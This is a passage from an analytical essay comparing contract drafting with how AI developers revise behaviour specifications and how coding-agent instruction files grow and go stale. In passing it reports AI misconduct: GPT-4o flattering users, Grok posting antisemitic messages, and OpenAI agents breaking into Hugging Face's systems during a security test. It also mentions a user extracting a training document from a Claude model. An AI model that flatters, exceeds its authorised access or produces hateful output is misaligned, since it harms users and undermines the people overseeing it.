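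This is a good reason not to reopen a clause on the day of a sale, but a much weaker reason not to correct the template between sales, when the main cost is a few hours of a lawyer's time. A lawyer also has to understand a flaw before deciding that it's tolerable, and many of the drafters Gulati and Scott interviewed did not understand the wording they were sending out.

Investors may not have known about the flaws either. Over two years, one of the three researchers behind *Contractual Landmines* wrote *Financial Times* articles with other colleagues about odd terms in the bonds of countries close to default. Scott and colleagues report that prices moved significantly after every article, which should not have happened if buyers had already allowed for the flaws. The results are preliminary, and any news about a country's contracts would matter more than usual when it is close to default.

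The defence also becomes less convincing as flaws accumulate. Every contract in the sample contained some flaws that favoured the government and some that favoured creditors who might refuse a settlement, so each side in a default can use some of them to support its case. Scott and colleagues expect this mainly to make disputes longer and more expensive, with no benefit to the parties from the flawed wording.

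## Revision histories of published AI behaviour specifications

Bond lawyers left the pari passu clause unchanged partly because investors and other law firms had to accept any new wording. An AI developer can revise its behaviour specification without anyone else's consent, so we might expect developers to fix bad wording quickly and delete rules they no longer need. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough versions of their specifications to check whether they do.

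### Where the comparison with contracts comes from

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares contracts with reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour during training. A designer cannot write a score for every situation, just as two firms cannot provide for every contingency. Suppose a robot earns points for carrying boxes across a room and a vase stands in its path. If the formula leaves out the vase, the robot has no reason to go around it. A human worker whose contract also leaves out vases would go around it because she knows her employer would not want it broken. The paper concludes that contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms, and that AI systems need some way to draw on the same sources.

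The comparison suits behaviour specifications even better, because they are in ordinary language. OpenAI has itself borrowed from contracts. In September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, it added a principle for agents, models that take actions such as placing an order or changing files. Under this principle, an agent should stay within the actions, subgoals and costs the user has agreed to, "like a consultant operating under a Scope of Work for a client".

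But nobody negotiates a specification with its author. A ChatGPT user can't strike out a term, as Rosacom's advisers could with a 35 per cent commission. The nearest thing to bargaining happens inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose changes, dozens have written some of the text, and people from several departments approve the result. Outsiders can comment. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also surveyed over 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and adopted some changes where they didn't.

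Users can also opt out of many of the specification's instructions. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave each instruction a level of authority. Users cannot override the highest levels, but they can override some defaults by asking explicitly and others, called guidelines, through context alone. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. These defaults resemble the default rules of contract law. ChatGPT's users may favour them as Korobkin's students did, especially as few users will have read them.

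No court or other outsider can tell OpenAI what the wording of its Model Spec requires, whereas a judge gave the pari passu clause a meaning its users had not expected. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution together with the case law that interprets it, and OpenAI writes both. In March 2026 it released test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, partly to check whether models interpret them as intended, and it also decides which interpretation is correct.

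A mistake in a specification can affect far more people at once than a mistake in a contract. The timely-notice clause at Softstar affected one project at a time. Suppose a developer adds a rule that its model should suggest professional help whenever a user seems to be in distress. Out of 100 million conversations, 100,000 involve someone in distress, and the model recognises all of them but also misreads 1 per cent of the others. The rule then helps 100,000 people and gives 999,000 people advice they don't need.

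Finally, a rule in a specification has no effect until the developer trains a model to follow it. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of the Spec. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach the opposite habit, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong answers elsewhere. Bad behaviour may therefore come from a gap in the text or a failure of training, and revising the text only addresses the gap.

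### The Model Spec from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024. It listed ten default behaviours (reproduced in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*), such as expressing uncertainty and asking clarifying questions. The next major version ran to 63 pages, up from 10, according to a Ukrainian news report, 24 Канал's *ChatGPT станет другим*.

The table lists the main versions and omits a smaller update from April 2025. The entries from September 2025 to August 2026 rely on OpenAI's release notes. Those for October 2026 rely on the copy in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* and on *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, in which the blogger thezvi compares the old and new texts.

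| Version | What prompted it | Main additions | Main removals or replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (about 10 pages) | First publication | Objectives, rules and ten default behaviours | |
| February 2025 (63 pages) | Public feedback and a year of publicised AI incidents | A full account of when models should refuse; "Seek the truth together"; guidance against flattery | The default "Don't try to change anyone's mind" |
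| 12 September 2025 | ChatGPT Agent; public survey | Limits on what agents may do; "No other objectives"; more on personality | The "Platform" level of authority, now "Root"; the old style of refusal |
| 27 October 2025 (about 240,000 characters) | Users' well-being | Guidance on delusions and mania; "Respect real-world ties" | None announced |
| 18 December 2025 | Teenage users | Principles for users under 18 | None announced |
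| 18 August 2026 | Teenage users; models that reason before answering | More on relationships with teenagers; "Be clear about capabilities and limits"; handling of false premises | Guidance for older models that did not reason first |
| 29 October 2026 | More capable models taking more consequential actions | Five values as the new structure; sections on context, human agency and oversight | Most detailed style guidance; the sections "Love humanity" and "Be curious" |

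The table probably undercounts removals, because companies tend to announce what is new. OpenAI's 2025 notes mention copy edits and clarifications, which could include small deletions. Length is also hard to compare across versions. The October 2025 text has roughly 40,000 words, or 80 pages of 3,000 characters each, but the page count depends on the layout.

Through 2025, revisions mostly added provisions, and some of these additions closely follow the Softstar pattern. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section for all users that discourages models from fostering isolation or emotional reliance. Two months later it added separate principles for teenagers, and eight months after that it clarified what kinds of relationship a model may have with them. With more foresight, OpenAI might have written the teenage rules when it first wrote about companionship, but it may also have needed time to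 consult experts, and a rule for adults does not settle what suits a 13-year-old.

### What OpenAI says drives revisions

In its March 2026 post, OpenAI writes that most updates to the Spec come from problems the public reports, problems its staff find in testing, changes in its safety policies that the Spec has to reflect, and new capabilities or products. The September 2025 principles for agents belong to the last group, since OpenAI wrote them after it released ChatGPT Agent that July.

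This is closer to Cyert and March's account of search after trouble than to Williamson's foresight. OpenAI also deliberately limits its foresight, and says it usually aims to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of what its models currently do. A specification that looked further ahead could become a wish list, and readers couldn't tell whether bad behaviour was a fault or reflected a plan that OpenAI hadn't carried out yet.

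Developers sometimes change a model before they update its specification. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's main models, to respond better to people in distress. It added the guidance on delusions and mania to the Spec more than three weeks later. OpenAI describes much of its work on the Spec as translating existing policy into simpler and more consistent language. When a revision does this, its date marks when OpenAI published a decision that it may have made months earlier.

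### Rules with an expiry date

OpenAI also gives reasons for writing down rules that a clever model might infer. Outsiders can object to a rule that is public, and OpenAI's departments can discuss it more concretely. Detailed rules also make up for a model's lack of ability, and a drafter can delete rules written for that reason once the model no longer needs them.

For example, one section of OpenAI's specification advised earlier models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that its models now learn to do this in training, and that August it removed outdated guidance for models that did not reason before answering. OpenAI's staff knew what the rule was for and could tell when to drop it, unlike an engineer who inherits Softstar's timeliness clause.

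The style rules changed in the same way, on a larger scale. In September 2025 OpenAI expanded its guidance on the model's default personality. In the next month's version, it defended such defaults with the example of a request for code, where the model has to decide whether to explain the code or just supply it. OpenAI wrote that a model could in theory work this out from general principles, but that doing so each time was impractical and made its behaviour less predictable.

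A year later, OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI now thinks style should adapt to each person's language, culture and preferences, judged from their feedback and context. This gives up some of the predictability that OpenAI had wanted before. The change makes sense if models have become better at interpreting context. OpenAI implies that they have, but comparing the two texts can't confirm it.

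OpenAI seems to have foreseen that a model that adapts to what people like may also tell them what they want to hear. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that objectivity therefore remains a stronger default. A user can ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not infer that wish from its guess about what would please them. In one new example, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat later asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should still give both sides. OpenAI introduced the rule about adapting to users and the limit on it together, whereas at Softstar the clause that offset the written-request rule came three contracts later.

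Thezvi objects that the deletions went too far. "Love humanity" and "Be curious" had been whole sections, and thezvi argues that loving humanity is not a matter of style. The objection seems fair. Deleting rules by category is quick, but it may remove some that somebody included for another reason.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's first published constitution, from May 2023, was a list of short principles. It drew on the United Nations' declaration of human rights, Apple's terms of service and rules that the AI company DeepMind had written for a chatbot. A model judged which of two answers better followed a principle from the list, and Anthropic used those judgements in training.

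Anthropic said it had found many of the principles by trial and error. The trained model sometimes became judgemental or annoying, so the researchers added principles that favoured a proportionate response, including one against sounding condescending. The late notices at Softstar led to a second rule in the same way. Anthropic also found that long, specific principles tended to work less well than broad ones.

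In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles for Claude with a document of about 23,000 words that explains its reasoning. The document still contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons, but most of it describes the character and judgement that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic expects to keep revising the document and says that parts of it will probably look wrong in hindsight.

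Anthropic rewrote its specification mainly because it thought a model would cope better with unforeseen situations if it understood why it should behave in a certain way. It also worried that a narrow rule can teach a broad lesson. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, even when this wouldn't help them, Claude might come to see itself as an entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Anthropic presented this as a risk, not as something it had measured. If it is right, AI specifications differ from contracts in an important way. Softstar's timeliness clause could affect when engineers sent notices, but it could hardly change how they wrote software, whereas changing one rule for a model might also change its behaviour in situations the rule doesn't cover.

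OpenAI argues that explicit rules should be kept because intelligence does not settle questions of value, such as which content a model should refuse to produce. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would make all those decisions and people would have nothing specific to dispute. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, predicts that a purely rule-based approach will fail as models become much more capable. Anthropic and OpenAI may be worried about different failures, since Anthropic's argument is about cases that the rules miss and OpenAI's is about who decides.

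The October 2026 version of the Model Spec moved some way towards explaining its reasons. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, this echoes Anthropic's approach. Thezvi, who compared the wording, thinks the gap between the two approaches has widened, because OpenAI kept rules of action and dropped language about kindness and curiosity. Both can be right, since CNA described the general use of written values and thezvi described which values OpenAI chose.

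### Flattery in GPT-4o

Tracing an incident to the specification's text shows whether developers respond by changing the wording or something else. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon found that it praised obviously bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later said that several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that limited flattery.

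Since February 2025, the Model Spec had already included guidance that models should give honest feedback instead of unearned praise, and keep their factual answers the same however a user phrases the question. But OpenAI had no specific check for flattery before a release. Its main fixes were to withdraw the update and change how it approved new ones.

The only text that changed immediately was the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. The programmer Simon Willison compared the versions and found that OpenAI had removed a line about matching the user's "vibe" and added one about avoiding flattery. This local fix was sensible for an emergency, but it did not solve the problem permanently. On 29 October 2026, when the written rule was 20 months old, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-6 for some ChatGPT users to reduce "overly flattering language". It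 published the five values the same day.

In the April incident, the Model Spec's text was right and the behaviour was wrong, so a researcher who looked for learning only in the Model Spec might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had ignored the incident. The same can happen with contracts. If a supplier delivers late under a contract with a clear deadline, the firms have no reason to rewrite the deadline.

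### Edits to Grok's system prompt

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after the chatbot had brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt.

In early July 2025, xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had been complaining that Grok relied too much on mainstream media. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler, and xAI deleted the line. Users then noticed that a newer version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, and xAI added an instruction telling Grok to form its own view.

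Each edit was a response to the latest complaint, and at least the first edit seems to have caused the next complaint. The published prompt may not have been the main cause of the problem. In its apology, xAI said that outdated instructions in a separate piece of code had been active for 16 hours. They included instructions not to be afraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering. If that account is correct, deleting the line from the published prompt removed a bad instruction but not the one that caused most of the harm. Outsiders can't check this, because the published prompts did not show how the whole system assembled Grok's instructions.

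A developer can replace a system prompt in minutes without training a new model. This is convenient in an emergency, but it also tempts developers to make untested corrections.

### After the Hugging Face attack

The October 2026 Model Spec may contain a more considered response to an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face during a security test. CNA noted that the new version followed growing scrutiny after the attack. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gave a more general explanation, saying that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

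The new version's content fits the incident well. It includes a root-level rule, which no user can override, that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless told otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. Thezvi also found a warning against getting around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly, and a new section on supporting human oversight and correction. The timing fits less well, because OpenAI's first version after the attack, published on 18 August, was mainly about teenagers, false premises and the model's limits.

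If the attack did prompt these changes, the fix was broader than the first repairs at Softstar. OpenAI could have written a rule only against attacking other companies during security tests, but the new rule also covers a model that deletes a customer's files because it thinks it is in a training exercise. As thezvi points out, though, the rule oddly covers only side effects. A break-in that a model carries out as a step towards its goal is arguably a direct effect.

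In the same version, OpenAI moved its general principle on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Thezvi dislikes the change, but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference because users could already do much the same. Infobae reports that the revised principle has clearer directions on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. OpenAI has thus tightened the rule for tests while giving users more formal control over side effects elsewhere. That could be sensible if most side effects are ordinary ones users should be able to accept, such as an agent renaming files. But it makes the Spec depend more on models recognising which rule applies.

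### Accumulation, pruning and rewriting

OpenAI first added rules to the Model Spec and later began to remove some. The October 2026 version is better described as regrouped and pruned than as wholly rewritten, despite its five new headings and its use of "GPT" in place of "the assistant". thezvi found that OpenAI had only moved or reworded many sections, had kept the same red lines and had left the order of authority essentially unchanged, and judged the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. OpenAI also says that the five values were already present. The document may not be shorter, since OpenAI added several pages on how to use context.

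Anthropic completely rewrote Claude's constitution, at least in its public form, because it had concluded that a list was the wrong kind of document. Adding or removing items would not have helped.

OpenAI deleted advice that better models no longer needed and rules about matters of taste, but kept its firmest prohibitions. Argyres and colleagues expected firms to be cautious about deleting contingency clauses, and the same caution would explain why rules about disasters last. A developer can test whether a model still needs reminding to show its working, but a year without a catastrophe is little evidence of whether a rule against causing one is still necessary. If this explanation is right, specifications will gradually come to consist of rules against rare and serious harms, plus whatever guidance suits the current models. This is a guess, because only two versions announce much pruning.

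### What the public versions leave out

OpenAI says its public Model Spec is fully consistent with the behaviour the company intends but may omit details. It does not publish every internal policy distinction or training method. It can also insert system messages that users don't see, although it has promised not to use them in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. A rule removed from the Spec could therefore remain in an internal guideline, the training data or the model's learned behaviour. The retired style guidance is the obvious candidate, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its trainers have stopped using it.

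Anthropic's record shows how large such gaps can be. Its public constitution changed little between 2023 and January 2026. But in late 2025 a user extracted a long text about Claude's character from one of Anthropic's models, and Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads that work, confirmed that it was based on a real document used in training. Anthropic therefore made at least part of the change from a list to an essay gradually, then published it all at once. It also gives Claude more specific guidelines on some subjects, and says that the constitution doesn't fully cover some specialised models.

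A researcher with only the public versions is in much the same position as one with only MultiGoods' first contract and its sixth-year revision. They would need the drafts and the comments on them to find out whether a rule came from an incident, a product launch or a lawyer's request. OpenAI must have many of these, since it invites all its employees to comment. Its public changelog records what changed in each version but usually not which incident, if any, led to the change.

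## How AI instructions are copied, and what makes them hard to change

Anthropic named its sources when it borrowed from the United Nations' declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service for Claude's first constitution, and it chose them for a purpose. It used Apple's terms for subjects, such as data privacy, that were not major concerns when the declaration was adopted in 1948.

In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI announced that it was putting the February 2025 version of its behaviour specification in the public domain, and Anthropic did the same with its 2026 constitution. Other developers can now copy either text, or a single rule from it, without asking permission. OpenAI also posted its text on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with prompts for testing whether a model follows it. A developer who copies a rule gets the wording and perhaps the tests, but doesn't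 learn what incident prompted the rule and has to go back to the source for later corrections. Copies may also be hard to trace, because developers don't have to credit the source.

Copying is much easier to trace in instruction files, the text files that give AI coding agents directions for working on a software project. A typical line gives the command for running the tests or forbids the agent to edit a certain folder. Many of these projects are public and keep every earlier version of their files, so researchers can see when each line was added or removed, which they can rarely do for a contract.

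An instruction file should be much easier to change than a behaviour specification. The agent reads the file at the start of a session, so a new line takes effect without any training. Usually one programmer maintains it, and no other party has to agree to changes. If old instructions still pile up in these files, negotiation and training can't be the only causes.

### What happens to the copies

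Jiang and Nam (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, collected the rules that 401 public projects had written for Cursor, an AI code editor. Of the lines in these rules, 28.7 per cent were exact duplicates. Programmers had copied from the documentation of software they used, from similar projects and from public collections of template rules. Among projects whose rules were not complete copies, the average project had duplicated 16.3 per cent of its lines, and the ten with the most duplication had each duplicated more than 96 per cent.

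Duplication was more common among instructions about how the AI should respond, such as asking a question when a request is unclear. These instructions most resemble the rules in a behaviour specification, and they are easy to copy into other projects because they mention nothing specific to one project. The count is approximate because it misses reworded copies and may include stock phrases that two people wrote independently.

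Some of this copying is sensible. One project copied a line about which version of a tool to use from the tool's makers, who should know which version is best. But the copy will be out of date if the makers later change their advice and the project doesn't update it.

Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, studied the copying of agent skills, which are folders of instructions, often with small programs, that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. Seddik reconstructed about 2.2 million cases of a project acquiring a skill and found that only 20.9 per cent of copies followed a later edit of their source. Research that Seddik cites found that programmers who copy ordinary code adopt later security fixes in 47 to 84 per cent of cases. But they have a stronger reason to adopt a security fix than an ordinary edit, so the comparison makes skills look a little worse than it should.

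Projects usually copied whole catalogues of skills at once, so their owners may never have read some of the instructions they adopted. Skills meant for other agents often named tools that only Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides. The phrase "the licence fee" in Pell's contracts is a similar leftover. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) describes a marketplace with over two million listings and notes that skills circulate without version numbers or any record of which came from which. An owner who wanted to update a copy might therefore not know where to find a newer version.

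When identical copies of a skill belonged to one owner, the odds that a change reached all of them were 3.3 times as high as when they had different owners, after allowing for the number of copies and their content. Overall, only 11.1 per cent of changes reached every copy. These figures are more reliable than the 20.9 per cent because they don't depend on knowing who copied from whom, which Seddik had to infer from dates. Where an installation program had recorded the true source, this method identified it in only 26.7 per cent of cases and usually picked a large catalogue instead.

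Instructions can also diverge within a single project. Different agents look for different files, so projects that use several agents often keep several files. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, examined 3,387 instruction files from 1,000 projects. Among the more popular projects with any such file, 42.2 per cent had files in at least two formats. One of these projects, a location-tracking program called Dawarich, has one file telling agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier and another telling them to use Biome instead.

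Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic in the same project. In 16.1 per cent of pairs, an agent would act differently depending on which file it read, though they found no direct contradictions. Some of these differences may be deliberate, since half of the 386 pairs applied to different parts of the project. Section headings don't help to keep the files consistent, because when a project had files for both Claude Code and other agents, the two covered nearly the same topics but shared only about a quarter of their headings.

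### How the files grow

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied the editing histories of 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 projects. Depending on the agent, 59 to 67 per cent of the files had changed more than once. The median edit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every agent. Two of the researchers also labelled what each of 100 edits did, and a third settled disagreements.

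Two other studies counted differently and found a similar balance. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) covered an earlier kind of AI instruction, the prompts that programmers write into their software, in 243 projects up to August 2024. Shanto and colleagues counted the section headings that appeared in or disappeared from instruction files, and the totals below are the sums of their figures for 16 topics.

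| Study | What it counted | Additions | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompting in the Wild* | Changes to parts of prompts | 440 | 129 |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Labels on 100 edits to instruction files | 78 | 19 |
| Shanto and colleagues | Section headings in instruction files | 4,297 | 1,099 |

Programmers made three to four additions, or slightly more, for each deletion. The two studies of instruction files drew their projects from the same larger collection, so they are not fully independent. Programmers also often reworded existing text. In *Prompting in the Wild*, changes to the meaning of existing parts were almost as common as additions.

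Some additions look like the repairs that Softstar and HW Inc. made. For GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, Shanto and colleagues found that 48.2 per cent of edits to the instructions came within 14 days of an agent's work failing or needing heavy review. In Claude Code files, by contrast, 65.2 per cent of edits were made alongside changes to the code. These figures measure only timing. In a busy project, some agent has probably failed in any given fortnight, so the Copilot figure may overstate how much people were learning from failures.

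### Why nobody deletes the old lines

A file may grow simply because its project does. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tested this by following 247,694 instructions in 1,867 projects. The files more than tripled in size on average over their recorded histories. The chance that someone would delete an instruction fell as it aged, though it should have risen if instructions went out of date as projects changed. Programmers were also 1.33 times as likely to delete their own instructions as other people's.

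Chakrabarti suggests that people forget why an instruction is there and then don't dare to remove it. It is hard to test whether an instruction is needed, because instructions can overlap. Suppose two lines in a file both lead an agent to run the tests. Removing either one changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary, but removing both causes trouble. To be certain which lines matter, a programmer would have to try every combination, which is about 550 billion for the 39 instructions in the sample's median file. Someone who remembers why a line is there only has to check whether that reason still holds.

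About half of the instructions had disappeared by the end of the records. Two thirds of those went in wholesale rewrites, in which a single edit removed at least three quarters of a file. Only about one in six of all the instructions were removed by ordinary deletion. Chakrabarti compared growth before and after the first rewrite in 52 files. The rewrite cut the median file by 73 per cent. The file then grew by 4.8 per cent with each edit, compared with 2.8 per cent before, but from a much smaller base. Ten edits later, the median file was still 61 per cent below its old size.

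The falling chance of deletion could have other causes, such as bad instructions being deleted early while good ones remain. Chakrabarti fitted a model of that kind and found that it matched the data worse. But the conclusion that people forget is still inferred from patterns of deletion, because nobody asked the programmers what they remembered.

An experiment provides more direct evidence, though it used AI models instead of programmers. Chakrabarti took writing tasks with checkable requirements, such as using a certain word exactly five times, and hid the requirements from a model that maintained a list of instructions for another model. The maintainer saw only reports of failures. After 51 rounds, the lists were 211 per cent longer than a reference list. When maintainers could attach a note to each instruction giving the reason for it, the lists ended only 1.4 per cent longer. Later maintainers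 could read the notes, but the writing model never saw them.

The short and long lists both led the writing model to meet 44 per cent of the hidden requirements, compared with about 86 per cent for the reference instructions. In a smaller version of the experiment, some maintainers received notes that belonged to unrelated tasks. They cut their lists just as far, but the share of requirements met was about five percentage points lower. It seems that notes of any kind made maintainers more willing to delete, but the deletions were safe only when the notes gave the right reasons.

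Chakrabarti also tried the method on instruction files from 11 real cases and reports that agents followed the pruned files 17.7 per cent better than the projects' own rewrites, which had made things worse. Compared with the original files, the improvement was small, from 42.1 to 44.2 per cent. Chakrabarti is the paper's only author, and had AI models do much of the work but reports having checked it. The paper's evidence on growth agrees with the other studies, but its explanation needs independent confirmation.

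### Whether the files are worth having

Programmers might tolerate a bloated file if it made their agents more successful. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects, with and without the files that the projects' programmers had written. The agents did 2.4 per cent better with those files and slightly worse with files written by AI models, but both differences were within the range of chance. The programmers' files raised the cost of running the agents by up to 19 per cent, and the AI-written files raised it by 20 to 23 per cent.

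The agents did respond to the files. They used a Python tool called uv 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no gain in correct solutions in three Python projects, though its sample was too small to rule out a gain of less than about 10 percentage points. It found that supplying instructions selectively avoided unnecessary runs of the full test suite.

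Both studies judged agents mainly by whether their code passed tests, which don't measure what many instructions are for, such as tidy variable names. Still, the results help to explain why people don't prune instruction files. A long file costs a little more in every session but causes no obvious failures. Similarly, the pari passu clause survived because its cost in any one bond was too small to notice.

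An outdated instruction can do more harm than a superfluous one. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a line telling agents to use a particular command for progress messages. The line may only have described the code at the time, but it still reads as an order if programmers later change the code and make it wrong. Claude Code adds a preface telling the model that the instruction file overrides its default behaviour and must be followed exactly. The model sees the current code only when it opens the relevant code file.

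Another kind of outdated line names a folder or file that programmers have since moved. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes outdated lines as common. An outdated instruction can misdirect an agent every day, whereas Pell's muddled liability cap matters only if the companies have a dispute. That should help people notice the outdated instruction, unless the agent works around the mistake or produces code that runs anyway.

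### What could make a behaviour specification hard to change

Training is one obstacle that OpenAI and Anthropic face and a programmer with an instruction file does not. A model's behaviour can lag well behind a new rule, as it did with flattery, and the model may retain what it learned in earlier training.

This makes behaviour hard to change, but it is less clear that it makes the text hard to change. OpenAI has repeatedly revised the Model Spec even though it knew its models lagged behind the text. It says that when training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec. So the text can be changed to match the model. That would be reasonable where the model's behaviour is better than what the drafters wrote, but a habit could also become a rule because it is hard to remove. The published versions don't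 show whether this has happened.

Tests based on a specification's wording may also make it harder to change. OpenAI uses its Model Spec Evals, the test scenarios it released in March 2026, to chart how well successive models comply with each section. If it changes a rule, the old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. Suppose a model passes 80 per cent of 1,000 tests. OpenAI then changes the rules behind 100 of them, and the model passes only 40 of those. It still passes 720 of the other 900, so its score falls to 76 per cent although its behaviour has not changed. If the next model scores 84 per cent, it appears to have improved by eight points, but four of those come from the rule change. OpenAI acknowledges an effect like this in its chart and calls it small.

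So far the tests don't seem to have stopped OpenAI from revising its document. It removed outdated guidance in August 2026 and reorganised the whole document in October, both after releasing the tests. New tests may also take little work to write, because a model can draft them for people to check, as OpenAI did with its first set of test prompts. Tests may even make rules easier to delete. Unlike bond lawyers, a drafter who suspects that a rule is unnecessary can train a model without it and see whether the scores change.

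Users may become attached to how a model behaves, whatever is in the text. The flattery incident is mixed evidence for this. Users' ratings had contributed to the problem, so people must have been rewarding the praise to some extent, but users also complained about it. Users can override most style defaults, so someone who likes an old style can often ask for it, which should soften objections to a new one. But OpenAI gives predictability as a reason for having defaults, and wants the Spec to evolve without becoming "an unstable moving target". Each revision reduces that predictability somewhat, including for businesses that have built products around the old behaviour.

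Approval can also slow changes, as it did with the templates at the consumer goods firm ConComp. OpenAI says that the people who approve changes to the Model Spec can often reach real agreement once they write down the trade-offs precisely enough. This is the company's own account, but the pace of its revisions is consistent with it.

Public commitments are probably the strongest obstacle to change, at least for the rules they cover. The Model Spec includes promises about OpenAI's own conduct, such as that it intends to train models for the user's benefit and not to increase revenue or keep people online longer than is good for them. Deleting a promise like that would be more awkward than deleting advice on bullet points. Governments had a similar worry about altering the pari passu clause. OpenAI presents the need to make any change explicit as an advantage of publishing rules.

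However, an explicit change may still attract little attention. In February 2025, OpenAI said it would no longer write a post about every update, so finding a deleted promise may require comparing versions. Like a voluntary commitment to publish, a law requiring developers to publish their specifications would presumably make removals visible without forbidding them. It might also discourage developers from making precise promises.

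### What makes revision cheap, and which contract problems remain

The clearest difference from bond contracts is that OpenAI and Anthropic each own their text, so they can correct it without waiting for a rival to go first or worrying that an investor will charge more for unfamiliar wording. In Seddik's figures, changes reached all the copies of a skill more often when one owner held them, which supports the idea that ownership matters.

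Instruction files tend to grow even when they have a single owner. In Shanto and colleagues' study, the median file had one author, and files still gained about four headings for each one they lost. A sole owner doesn't need anyone's agreement to delete a line but may have forgotten what it was for. A large developer may have the same problem if the employee who wrote a rule has moved to another team.

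A public change log helps less than we might expect. Instruction files come with a record of every change, and they grow anyway. The record contains the old wording but often little about why it was changed. *Prompting in the Wild* found messages as brief as "Tweak prompts" attached to such changes. Only 0.9 per cent of the instructions that Chakrabarti tracked included a reason. Files that recorded reasons went through 33 per cent fewer rewrites, but this may be because careful programmers both explain their instructions and manage them better in other ways.

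Claude's 2026 constitution explains many of its rules in the text itself, which should help future drafters as much as it is supposed to help the model. In Chakrabarti's experiment, the model doing the task never saw the notes, so a maintainer could change them freely. But Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution's explanations, so a drafter who corrects one may also change how the model behaves.

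The other advantage is that an author can replace the whole text, and no old version stays in force as it does with bonds. Developers and programmers both do this. A rewrite also lets the author delete instructions without justifying each deletion, which can be a weakness. In Chakrabarti's 11 cases, the projects' own rewrites removed about three quarters of the instructions, and agents then met fewer of the requirements than before. Thezvi complained of a similar loss, that OpenAI had dropped "Love humanity" along with its style rules. OpenAI can at least run its tests before and after a rewrite, which most programmers with an instruction file probably don't do.

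The contract problems that remain mostly involve missing knowledge. Drafters may not know why a rule is there, and rules against rare disasters are hard to test. Hallberg's problem, that the people who discover a fault don't write the next contract, is smaller at OpenAI, where any employee can propose a change. But a user who discovers a fault still depends on somebody reading the complaint. A flaw that suits the developer could also last because no other party helps with the drafting, as some flaws favouring governments have lasted in bonds.

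Copying between developers could also bring back the problem of ownership. If ten companies train models on rules from the public-domain Model Spec and OpenAI then finds a mistake in one of those rules, it can correct only its own version. Each of the other companies has to notice the correction, decide whether it applies and retrain its model. Most owners of copied skills did not keep up with changes to the original, even though updating a skill only meant replacing a text file.
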